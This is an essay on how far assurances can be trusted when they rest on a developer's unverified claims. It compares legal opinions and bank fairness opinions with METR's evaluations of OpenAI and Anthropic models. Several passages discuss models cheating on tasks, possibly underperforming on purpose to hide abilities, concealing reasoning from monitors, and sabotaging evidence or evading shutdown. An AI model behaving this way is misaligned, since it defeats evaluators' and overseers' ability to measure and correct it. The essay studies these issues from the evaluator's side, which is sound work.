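# How much weight to give an assurance that rests on a developer's own unverified description of its system

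## What these assurances are and what they rest on

An assurance is an outside party's stated conclusion about a system or a company, meant for others to rely on. Law firms, auditors and certification bodies have long issued assurances, and organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) models now issue them too. Many of these conclusions depend on facts supplied by the party under review, such as a borrower's statement that its directors approved a loan or an AI company's account of how it trained a model. If nobody checked those facts, a conclusion that depends on them can be no more reliable than the word of the party that supplied them.

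### The chain from developer to relying party

The developer builds the system and describes it. In law and finance, the developer's counterpart is the client, the issuer of securities or a company's management. The assessor is the outside party that studies the description and states a conclusion. The relying party is anyone who acts on that conclusion, such as a bank that lends, a hospital that buys software or a regulator that permits a product. In a financial audit, management prepares the accounts, the auditor gives an opinion on them, and investors who will never see the company's ledgers decide whether to buy its shares.

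Suppose a company wants to borrow and tells its lawyers that its directors voted for the loan on 3 March. That statement of fact is a representation, and a key one, because the lawyers could not conclude that the company had properly authorised the loan without a valid vote. The lawyers will probably also take it for granted that the signatures on the documents are genuine. This is an assumption, because nobody has given them evidence for it and the company may never have mentioned it. Verification would mean checking the vote or the signatures against evidence other than the company's word, for instance by attending the meeting or watching the directors sign.

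AI researchers use "verification" in much the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, defines it as confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. The paper reserves "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An assessor can evaluate a model extensively while verifying very little. It might run hundreds of tests and still have only the company's word that customers will get the same model.

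### Legal opinions, certificates and safety assessments

A legal opinion letter sets out a law firm's conclusions on points of law that matter to a deal. In the United States, the lawyers for one side sometimes deliver such a letter when the deal closes, because the other side has made it a condition of going ahead, as Keller and Weise (2019) explain in *Obtaining National Consensus on Key Opinion Practices*. A bank might refuse to release a loan until the borrower's own law firm has written that the borrower exists as a company, has authorised the loan and is bound by the agreement. The lawyers work for the borrower but write the letter for the bank to rely on, a tension that *Ethics, Obligations, and Potential Liability Related to Legal Opinion Letters* (2021) points out to municipal lawyers. Cole, in *Customary Practice and Diligence in Legal Opinion Letters, and Cross-Border Comparisons*,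 an account of a September 2025 panel of American and Canadian practitioners, says that the legal questions chosen determine which facts the lawyers need, and that those facts determine how much they must investigate.

A certificate of conformity is a certifier's statement that a product, a service or an organisation meets a written standard. The certifier learns what the organisation does from its documents and staff, usually tests some of it, and compares the result with the standard's requirements. A buyer of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, might ask the vendor for a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for such agents. AIUC-1 certification includes new technical tests every quarter. The American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC now pair it with a SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on a service company's controls over matters such as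 security. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the pairing as progress but warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. That warning holds even though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in buyers who demand more of it.

In a third-party safety assessment, an outside organisation judges what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether the developer's safeguards work. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary in September 2026 (METR, *Updates*). The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, separates assessments that confirm the developer's own work from those in which outsiders apply their own methods.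 Some confirmatory assessments consist entirely of reading documents, without testing the model, and these rely most on the developer's description.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai points out that the underlying accord also does not specify who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with work of very different rigour.

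### False descriptions, incomplete descriptions and bad reasoning

An assurance can go wrong because the developer's description was false, because it was true but left out something that mattered, or because someone reasoned badly from a true description. The invented examples below show how each error might arise.

| | False description | Incomplete description | Bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
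| **Legal opinion** | The company reports a board vote that never took place. | The vote took place, but the company does not mention an older contract that forbids new borrowing. | The lawyers misread the statute on who may sign. |
| **Certificate** | The vendor states that it deletes customer data after 30 days. It keeps the data. | The vendor describes its main product and omits a second system that handles the same data. | The certifier accepts a written policy where the standard demands a working control. |
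| **AI safety assessment** | The developer misstates what behaviour it rewarded in training. | The developer describes the released model truthfully and omits a stronger version that its staff use. | The evaluator infers from a failed test that the model lacks an ability, when better instructions would have brought it out. |

The Frontier Model Forum asks confirmatory reviewers to check a developer's work for "accuracy, completeness, and soundness of reasoning". How many of these a reviewer can check depends on what they get to see. An assessor might, for example, read only what the developer sent, without examining the system or any outside record.

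Such an assessor can catch bad reasoning, because it can see both the premises and the conclusion. It can notice a developer who treats an absence of evidence as evidence of absence, cites only the favourable results, or argues in a circle. METR (2026) found faults of this sort when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR objected that Anthropic's internal survey of model use was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. Anthropic had also given the reviewers non-public material, so they had more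 to go on than an ordinary reader. Even so, paperwork can expose a miscount of this kind but not a wrong answer given by a survey respondent.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations, and judged that Anthropic's report did not make an adequate case. Finding bad reasoning in a report therefore removes one reason to believe its conclusion, but does not prove the conclusion false or weaken any other evidence for it.

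An assessor who inspects nothing can catch some omissions in a developer's description but may miss others. If the developer's policy requires five tests and the developer reports four, the assessor can see that one is missing. An unmentioned internal version of the model is harder to notice, because everything the developer says about the released version can be true and consistent without it. If the assessor asks directly whether there are other versions, the developer must disclose them, refuse to answer or lie. This helps somewhat, because some people who would stay silent will not lie, but the assessor still has only the developer's word.

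An assessor who relies on a developer's description can detect a falsehood only if it contradicts another part of the description, public information, or something the assessor already knows. Even an honest developer may give a false description, because documents represent a safeguard's intended design rather than its actual operation, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. For example, an engineer may describe a filter without knowing that it stopped working a month ago.

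In legal practice, at least, the errors an assessor can catch at a desk seem to be the less common ones. Timothy Hoxie, a lawyer on the panel that Cole describes, observed that when an opinion runs into trouble, the problem is usually the facts and seldom the lawyers' understanding of the law. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count. If he is right, a law firm's skill in legal reasoning is little assurance against the most likely kind of error in its letter.

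### Why assessors rely on the developer at all

Past a certain point, checking costs more than the answer is worth. Steven Weise told the same panel that "Customary diligence is a floor, but it is also a ceiling", meaning that the usual amount of investigation reflects what makes economic sense in a deal as well as what care demands. A firm that insisted on interviewing every director before a routine loan would soon lose that kind of work. In AI, repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors more commonly repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold, and accept the rest. Brundage and colleagues build this trade-off into their proposed levels of assurance, in which a higher level costs more because the auditor takes less for granted.

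Confidentiality limits checking even when the assessor has enough money. Developers keep some secrets for commercial reasons and others to protect the public. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how they expect people to misuse models for chemical or biological weapons, because those details could help someone do it. Developers that do give assessors access generally negotiate each contract individually, on terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

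Confidentiality rules also restrict the assessor's own staff. METR (2026) explained that only the researchers directly involved may have information about a non-public model, and that they use codenames to discuss it. Such rules make developers more willing to share information, but they also prevent the relying party and most of the assessor's colleagues from re-examining the evidence.

Finally, some facts are known only to the developer. A borrower's lawyers, for example, know about a side agreement with a supplier only if the borrower tells them. Similarly, an AI developer knows which data it used to train a model and which behaviour it rewarded during training, but an outsider cannot simply read this off the finished model. The evidence is in the developer's logs and its staff's memories. An assessor with access to both can verify a good deal, but still depends on the developer to produce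 all the logs.

Payment is separate from this dependence on information. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but also that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, with no company involvement. An assessor working this way is free from the developer's conditions but goes without whatever the developer might have disclosed.

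### What an AI evaluator can and cannot observe

An outside evaluator can give an AI model questions and tasks and record its answers. With the developer's permission, the evaluator can also read the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The evaluator cannot use either source to learn how the developer trained the model, how staff use it inside the company, or whether the developer has undisclosed versions.

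These blind spots affect what a good test result means. A model may behave well in a test because it is safe, or because training has taught it to hide the behaviour that the test looks for. For its June 2026 evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR had remote access, the raw written reasoning and the company's answers to a questionnaire. It concluded that ruling out the second possibility takes deep access to internal systems (METR, 2026). A developer might also keep its most dangerous systems for its own staff, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Testing the public products would then not reveal what those systems can do.

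### The reader's task

A person who receives an assurance has to decide how far it should change a belief about the system. A person who writes one has to decide how strong a conclusion the evidence will bear. Both can work through the same steps, in an order that puts the facts about the checking before any judgement of its worth:

1. Separate what the developer told the assessor from what the assessor checked, and mark the key representations.
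2. Ask whether the rules or customs of the assessor's profession permitted it to take those representations on trust.
3. Identify the level of assurance, the named grade that shows how much checking stands behind the conclusion.
4. Test the developer's description against whatever other evidence exists.
5. Look for the signs that have accompanied false descriptions in the past.
6. Settle who bears the loss if the description proves false, since an assessor that stands to pay has a reason to check.
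7. Estimate how many times more probable the assurance would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This number, the likelihood ratio, determines how far the belief should move.

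## Separating what the assessor was told from what it checked

An assessor's report usually mixes facts the assessor established with information the developer supplied, sometimes in a single sentence. A reader can separate them by listing the statements the conclusion depends on and noting how the assessor knew each one. The reader can then ask how the conclusion would change if each statement were false.

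### Marking up a report

The list is easiest to make by working backwards from the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is safe to sell because it failed a set of dangerous tasks. That follows only if the model really failed, was trying to succeed, and is the same version the company is selling. The evaluator may have written down just the first condition. The other two are assumptions, and they belong on the list because the conclusion depends on them just as much.

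Each statement then gets a mark for the best support that the assessor had for it:

| Mark | What the assessor did | Example from law or finance | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Saw the fact directly | A lawyer attended the board meeting and watched the vote. | An evaluator read the reasoning that a model wrote during a task. |
| Tested | Ran a procedure that could have shown the statement to be false | An auditor picked 50 invoices and traced each one to a payment. | An evaluator gave the model a task that the developer said it could not do. |
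| Corroborated | Found support in evidence that the developer did not supply | A lawyer found the company in a public register. | An evaluator found a similar score in an unconnected laboratory's tests. |
| Taken on trust | Had only the developer's word | A lawyer accepted a letter stating that the board had voted. | An evaluator accepted the developer's account of how it trained the model. |

A developer cannot corroborate its own claims by repeating them. If a company's questionnaire answer agrees with what one of its researchers says in an interview, both statements still come from the company, as do board minutes that the company typed up.

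The verbs in a report help show which claims the assessor checked. "We measured" and "we reviewed" usually introduce the assessor's own work, while "the company indicated" and "we understand that" usually introduce what the developer told the assessor. If a report states a fact about the developer without giving a basis for it, a cautious reader will mark it "taken on trust". Some assessors make their basis clear from the start. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), for example, state at the outset of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from Anthropic's internal report.

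The last step is to suppose that each trusted statement in turn is false and go through the assessor's argument again. The conclusion may fail, weaken or still hold. A long report can contain dozens of trusted statements, of which only two or three are key representations, and those are the ones worth pursuing.

### What OpenAI asserted about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, is a good worked example because METR itself did much of the work of separating what it was told from what it checked. METR considered the danger of AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and of AI that can acquire computers and money, hold on to them and evade shutdown without human help. It concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5, and that another six months of development would also pose low risk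 if progress stayed on trend, though it could not rule out a sudden break.

METR reached this conclusion by measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. It then projected the figure six months ahead and argued that even a pessimistic projection, of less than 20 hours, was too low for either danger. The argument holds only if the measurement reflects what the model can do and the projection starts from the right place. METR could not settle either point by testing alone. On 5 November it sent OpenAI questions in a Developer Assurances checklist, and OpenAI answered the most critical parts five days later.

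METR published a table that pairs its own assumptions with summaries of OpenAI's assertions. METR stated that it had not independently verified the assertions and that it would "assume they are true for the purposes of this assessment". The first two columns below restate METR's table, and the third adds what would follow if an assertion were false.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertion | If the assertion is false |
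|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to hide relevant information or otherwise make METR's results misleading. | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities. It put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | The measured time horizon may be too low, and the model's written reasoning is poor evidence that it is not. |
| The model is not much better than existing models at underperforming on purpose or tampering with evidence. | The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from growth in training compute. There is no particular reason to expect GPT-5's written reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume. | METR may have missed deliberate underperformance. |
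| METR's results agree with the evidence available to OpenAI's researchers. | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts METR's core results. It has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. | OpenAI's staff may be getting much more out of the model than METR did. |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI. | OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work. It does not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. | The model could have interfered with the information that OpenAI gave METR. METR's own measurements would suffer less. |
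| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable. | OpenAI shared confidential information about them. | The projection for the next six months may be too low. |

The first row matters most, because almost everything else METR did depends on the model having shown its real abilities. In the second row, METR's assumption is about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the assertion about written reasoning is about GPT-5, the earlier model. This may be a mistake or a loose way of referring to the whole family, but taken literally, the assertion does not cover the model under evaluation.

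The last row is the hardest to judge because the public cannot see the information. METR's projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally for 60 days before the release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, so the resulting projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 does not depend on OpenAI's word. OpenAI's confidential information then made METR more confident that 20 hours was a safe upper limit, so that confidence rests partly on OpenAI's word.

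METR compared its result with two historical trends, in which time horizons double every seven months or every four months. By a rough calculation, a hidden lead of six months instead of two would double the projection on the faster trend to about 27 hours, past the 20-hour limit. That would not prove the model dangerous, because METR considered 20 hours to be below the dangerous level, but it would remove the margin on which the argument relied.

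METR also took some facts from OpenAI that do not appear in the table. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the version it had received four days earlier was the final one. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR collected its main results after the warning, but it does not describe checking for itself that the version it tested was the one OpenAI released.

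### The results that stand without OpenAI's word

METR ran the model on 170 tasks for which it had estimates of how long a skilled person would take. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That version of the model achieved this result under METR's conditions, regardless of what OpenAI disclosed.

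METR then checked whether its own methods might have made the score too low. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs for possible cheating, where a model exploits a flaw in a task instead of solving it. METR's staff judged 14 of them to be real cheating and scored them as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven tasks that METR had identified as problematic gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Making both changes gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours to more than 17 hours, and METR still considered this far from concerning.

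METR also tried the model with other scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The model did worse with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with METR's, with an estimated time horizon of under an hour, although METR could not run it on exactly the same tasks. This partly checks the third row of the table, since it makes it less likely that METR was handicapping the model with poor software, but it cannot reveal a technique that OpenAI kept to itself. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, as GPT-5 had.

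All these results rest on the assumption that the model was trying. METR thought that a model like this could recognise its tests fairly easily, so the model could in principle have underperformed on purpose. METR examined the model's written reasoning in 81 transcripts and found no sign that it had. An automated monitor, which METR used for part of this check, flagged seven runs, but manual review showed that all seven were false alarms. In earlier trials, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about deliberate underperformance. METR called its own evidence on this point weak.

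METR's staff and software read the transcripts, but the review was not fully independent of OpenAI. Written reasoning is good evidence of a model's intentions only if training has not taught the model to conceal them, and METR relied on OpenAI for that fact. The contents of the transcripts therefore count as "observed", but the inference that the model was not holding back is at least partly "taken on trust". METR's experience with earlier models gave that inference some further support, since METR knew of no case in which one had tried to hide general programming ability.

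Without OpenAI's assertions, a reader still has good evidence that the model performed slightly better than GPT-5 and failed at very long tasks. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI had made a great leap, but it is much weaker evidence against a leap that OpenAI had hidden.

### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5.5

METR had introduced its checklist a few months earlier, for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading, and that extending the approach would take considerable work as models became more capable. The checklist revealed a dependence on OpenAI that already existed, because an evaluator who publishes only a test score makes many of the same assumptions about training and hidden tools without stating them.

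Measurement had become harder by June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as robust.

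METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had also supplied benchmark scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR used those to cross-check a measurement it trusted. The conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on OpenAI's scores, so if they were wrong, METR would have had little evidence for it besides the trend.

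METR also disclosed less this time. It listed what OpenAI had provided, including updated answers to a questionnaire, but did not publish the answers or pair them with its assumptions. Readers therefore know that OpenAI made claims to METR, but not what it claimed.

By stating what it did not check, an assessor stops readers from assuming that it did. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) began by setting out two questions: whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. It also stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it was not assessing the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches what people intend.

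A developer's summary of an assessment can easily leave out the exclusions. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic stated that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may well be true even if the testing did not verify the determination. The full document, which is long and technical, includes METR's summary with its exclusions. A customer who sees only the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reads that METR was among the evaluators that tested the model before release.

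The balance between testing and trust varies even among METR's evaluations of a single company's models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff), and used its own tests as a complement. For Claude Mythos 5.2, two months later, METR (2026) gave its basis for a specific conclusion. It judged the model a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of a strong result on one research task and what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. That conclusion therefore rests partly on testing and partly on trust, but METR's wording does not show whether the test result would have been enough alone.

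Confidentiality makes it harder to mark what an assessor checked and what it was only told. METR saw far more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The public has to take METR's word for any redacted evidence that METR checked, and Anthropic's word as well for any redacted statement that METR only received.

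### What banks must disclose about a fairness opinion

METR chose to publish its table of OpenAI's assertions. American investment banks must follow a rule about disclosing what they have verified, but it requires less than METR disclosed.

The rule concerns fairness opinions, which are letters from a bank stating that the price in a merger or a sale of a company is fair from a financial point of view. "Fair" means within an acceptable range, and the bank does not usually claim that the price is the best available. Directors obtain these letters to show that they took care over the decision. The practice became common after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board had breached its duty by approving a merger without adequate information, including about the company's value. The bank addresses the letter to the directors, but shareholders often receive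 a copy before they vote.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American securities firms. Its *5150. Fairness Opinions* requires a bank to make disclosures if it knows, or has reason to know, that public shareholders will receive its fairness opinion or a description of it. The bank must disclose whether it independently verified any of the company's information that formed a substantial basis for the opinion and, if so, describe what it verified. The rule does not require the bank to verify anything. As worded, the disclosure duty covers only information from the company that requested the opinion, so it would not cover a forecast that the bank obtained directly from the other side of a merger.

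FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had originally proposed a stricter rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve such rules, published the proposal for comment in *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2006). A bank would have had to name each category of company information that formed a substantial basis for its opinion and state whether it had verified that information. NASD's examples included projected earnings and revenues, expected cost savings, and industry growth rates. NASD said that a blanket statement that the bank had not verified the information would not be enough. The SEC asked the public whether banks should also have to describe the type of verification they had done, and whether the rule should require verification outright.

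The final rule dropped the duty to list categories of unverified information. The SEC's approval order, published in the Federal Register as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; National Association of Securities Dealers, Inc* (2007), records that two commenters wanted to delete the disclosure requirement because it was unclear what "verify" meant. One argued that banks could not verify this information in most cases, so a list of categories would mean nothing to investors. FINRA agreed that such a list would not give investors meaningful guidance, particularly when the bank had not verified the information. FINRA's guidance to firms, *SEC Approves New NASD Rule 2290 Regarding Fairness Opinions* (2007), confirms that a bank that has verified nothing may use a blanket statement. The rule took effect in December 2007 and is now Rule 5150.

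| Situation | 2006 proposal | Rule as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The bank verified nothing. | Name each category that formed a substantial basis, and state that the bank did not verify it. | Make one blanket statement. |
| The bank verified some information. | Name every such category, and give the status of each. | Describe the information or categories that the bank verified. |
| The bank has a method of verification. | No duty to explain it. | No duty to explain it, though FINRA notes that the bank may wish to. |

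A bank that checks last year's revenue but not next year's forecast must therefore describe the revenue check but need not mention the forecast. Shareholders have to notice for themselves that the description leaves out the forecast. The rule also requires more writing from a bank that checks something than from one that checks nothing, which creates a small, odd incentive not to check.

### Whether a blanket disclaimer is enough

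When NASD first consulted on the idea, nearly everyone who commented on verification said that banks already routinely disclosed that they did not verify the company's information. Most of them argued that this made a rule unnecessary. That the disclosure is routine is also the best reason to think readers learn little from it. If banks write the same sentence about a deal based on audited accounts and a deal based on a hopeful forecast, a shareholder cannot tell from it which kind of deal is on offer.

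A blanket disclaimer such as "information supplied by the company" also leaves readers unable to follow up, because it doesn't identify any particular document or forecast. Standard & Poor's valuation business, commenting on the NASD plan, suggested that each opinion include a "List of Documents Relied Upon", like the one that accompanies an expert's report in commercial litigation. A shareholder with such a list could at least ask the directors about a particular forecast.

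Other commenters argued that banks' contracts did not call for verification and that specialists such as forensic accountants would do it better. These are fair objections to making banks verify the information, but NASD had not proposed that. Listing the information takes much less work than checking it, since the bank's staff already know which figures they put into their valuation.

The complaint about the word "verify" is stronger. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's profit against a record, because the profit does not exist yet. A bank can compare the forecast with past growth or with competitors' results, but one bank might call that verification while another would not. A bare "yes" or "no" beside each category would therefore cover very different amounts of work. Requiring banks to describe what they did, as the SEC had suggested, would have solved much of this problem, but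 FINRA left that to the banks' discretion.

Partial checks can also give false comfort. If a bank confirms last year's revenue and writes "verified" beside it, readers may feel surer of the whole valuation, even though the price depends mainly on a forecast that nobody checked. Desai's warning about narrow reports applies here too. A plain statement that the bank verified nothing cannot mislead readers in this way. It is unclear how often readers make this mistake, because the SEC's accounts of the verification debate report practitioners' views and cite no study of how shareholders read these statements.

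FINRA had a point about the list NASD had proposed, since a column of categories each marked "not verified" adds little to a single sentence that covers them all. METR's table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also has the same status in every row, because METR verified none of the assertions, but it is far more useful than a blanket disclaimer. METR set each assertion beside the assumption it supports, so a reader can work out how the conclusion depends on it. The assertions are also specific enough for someone to contradict, unlike a sentence stating only that METR had relied on information from OpenAI. For example, an OpenAI employee who knew that the company was relying on the model for critical safety work could recognise the fourth row as false.

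### A model disclosure

A more useful disclosure would list each representation with its source, the assessor's check, and the effect on the conclusion if the representation is false. NASD's proposal had no equivalent of the last item.

NASD quoted a typical blanket disclaimer from a comment letter by the investment bank Houlihan Lokey. In it, the bank states that it has not independently verified "the accuracy and completeness of the information supplied to us" and takes no responsibility for it. To see what a fuller version would look like, imagine that a buyer offers $46 a share for a company. Management forecasts an operating profit of $400 million next year, and similar companies have sold for 11 to 13 times their operating profit. That makes the business worth between $4.4 billion and $5.2 billion. With no debt and 100 million shares, the range is $44 to $52 a share, and the bank concludes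 that $46 is fair. Its disclosure could read:

| Representation | Source | Check made | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit will be $400 million next year. | Finance director's forecast, 2 March | We compared it with past results. Profit grew faster than this in each of the last three years. We did not check the forecast itself. | At $440 million, the range is $48.40 to $57.20, and $46 is too low. |
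| The five companies on management's list are the right ones to compare. | Management's list, 5 March | None. We took the sale prices from public filings but did not look for other companies. | If better comparisons sold for 12 to 14 times profit, the range starts at $48, and $46 is too low. |
| The company has 100 million shares. | Company secretary's letter, 6 March | The figure matches the annual report, which the company also wrote. | At 95 million shares, the range starts at $46.32, and $46 is slightly too low. |
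| The company has no debt. | Finance director's letter, 6 March | None. | With $200 million of debt, the range is $42 to $50, and $46 is still fair. |
| No other buyer has made an offer this year. | Chief executive's written answer to our question, 9 March | None. | An offer above $52 would suggest that our range is too low. |

The bank in this example has not independently verified any of the company's statements, so it could truthfully have used the blanket disclaimer instead. A shareholder would then have missed the most important fact in the table, that management expects profit to grow more slowly than in recent years. This matters because a low forecast makes a low offer look fair. There may be a good explanation for the forecast, but the shareholder now knows to ask for it. The shareholder can also see that the unchecked statement about debt matters less, because even a $200 million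 error would not change the conclusion.

The "check made" column describes what the bank did instead of using the word "verified", which removes the ambiguity that troubled FINRA's commenters. It also shows when the bank only compared one company statement with another. The last row covers a rival offer that management might have left out, so the bank asked about it directly and recorded the answer. The bank can fill in the final column by changing one figure at a time and recalculating, which takes minutes once the valuation exists.

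AI evaluators will often have to describe the effect of a false claim in words, because they have no single formula to recalculate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could have added a row stating that the version it tested was the one OpenAI released. The row would list OpenAI's message of 11 November as the source and note that, if the claim is false, the measurements describe a different model. Confidential information can have a row too, as long as the assessor names its subject. METR's table entry for the 20-hour limit mentions only confidential information about its assumptions, but a footnote connects that information to the 60-day allowance for internal use. Including that detail in the table would have let readers see which part of the projection depended on OpenAI's word, without requiring OpenAI to reveal the information.

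## When an assessor may rely on what it is told

Once a reader knows which statements an assessor took on trust, the next question is whether the assessor's profession permitted that trust. American lawyers have the most explicit rules on this, which they wrote for closing opinions, the opinion letters they deliver when a deal closes. Auditors' levels of assurance include separate rules about statements from management.

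### The rules for closing opinions

The lawyers' rules are in the *Statement of Opinion Practices*. A committee of more than 25 members drafted it, and Keller and Weise note that the members included lawyers who advise the recipients of opinions as well as lawyers who give them. That makes the rules more credible, since opinion givers alone would have had reason to go easy on themselves. *The Business Lawyer* published the final text in 2019, and many bar groups have approved it, according to the California Lawyers Association's *A Message from the Opinions Committee*.

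Four rules deal with reliance, in the text that the Joint Committee on Statement of Opinion Practices (2017) approved two years before publication:

- Lawyers may rely on facts that other people supply, including their own client, unless they know the information to be false or unreliable.
- They should not base an opinion on a representation that is "tantamount to the legal conclusion it expresses".
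- They should not base an opinion on an unstated assumption that they know to be incorrect or unreliable.
- They should not give an opinion that they recognise will mislead the recipient about the matters it addresses.

Information may be unreliable because it looks irregular or comes from the wrong person. A certificate about a board vote would look irregular if it were dated before the meeting, and would come from the wrong person if a receptionist had signed it.

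The rule about conclusions stops a client from writing its own legal opinion. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a borrower has properly authorised a loan. If the borrower certifies that it "has duly authorised the loan" and the lawyers repeat this, they have added no analysis of their own. The borrower should instead certify that five named directors met on 3 March and that four of them voted in favour. The lawyers can then apply the company's rules and the law to those facts. As an exception, appropriate government officials may certify a legal conclusion.

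Lawyers leave some assumptions in a legal opinion unstated because these apply to every deal, for example that signatures are genuine and that copies match the originals. They have more freedom with assumptions they state. A stated assumption can even be incorrect, as long as the lawyers do not recognise that it will make the opinion misleading. This makes sense when the recipient is a bank with its own lawyers, because the bank can read the assumption, object to it and refuse to lend until somebody checks it.

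On whether an opinion will mislead, the *Statement* refers lawyers to a 1998 report by the TriBar Opinion Committee, a group that began with three New York bar associations. Under that report, lawyers should ask whether the opinion will cause the recipient "to misevaluate the specific opinion given". An opinion can therefore break the rule even if every sentence in it is true.

The *Statement* also limits how far lawyers must search. They need not question everyone at their firm or go through all its records, unless they recognise that a particular colleague or file probably has information they need. If the minutes of some old board meetings are missing, lawyers may presume the meetings were in order unless the surviving records suggest otherwise or something else makes the presumption inappropriate.

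A lawyer can follow all these rules and still pass on a client's lie. If the lawyer followed them, the bank can conclude that the lawyer behaved properly and knew of nothing that contradicted the client, but it learns little else about whether the client told the truth.

### What the adviser knew and what the adviser should have known

In the *Statement*, to "know" something means to have actual knowledge of it. The US Treasury has a stricter rule for written advice on federal tax, in section 10.37 of Circular 230, the regulations for lawyers, accountants and others who practise before the Internal Revenue Service. Under the version the Treasury adopted in 2014, advisers must make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts. They may not rely on a representation if they know, or reasonably should know, that it or any assumption behind it is incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent.

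The two tests can give different answers on the same facts. Suppose a company borrows $5 million from a private lender. The director who owns most of the company also secretly owns the lender, but signs a certificate stating that no director has any interest in it. The company's lawyer relies on this certificate for a closing opinion that the board properly approved the loan, and for written advice on how to treat the interest payments for tax. The director's secret could matter to both, because a conflict of interest can affect the board's approval and some tax rules treat loans between related parties differently. A form in the lawyer's file shows the lender's address, which is also the director's home address on the certificate. The lawyer has read both documents without noticing the match.

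| What the lawyer had | Closing opinion | Tax advice |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a connection | The lawyer may rely on the certificate. | The lawyer may rely on it after reasonable efforts to find the facts. |
| Matching addresses that the lawyer did not notice | The lawyer may rely on it, because the lawyer does not know that it is false or unreliable. | The lawyer may not rely on it if a reasonable adviser would have noticed. |
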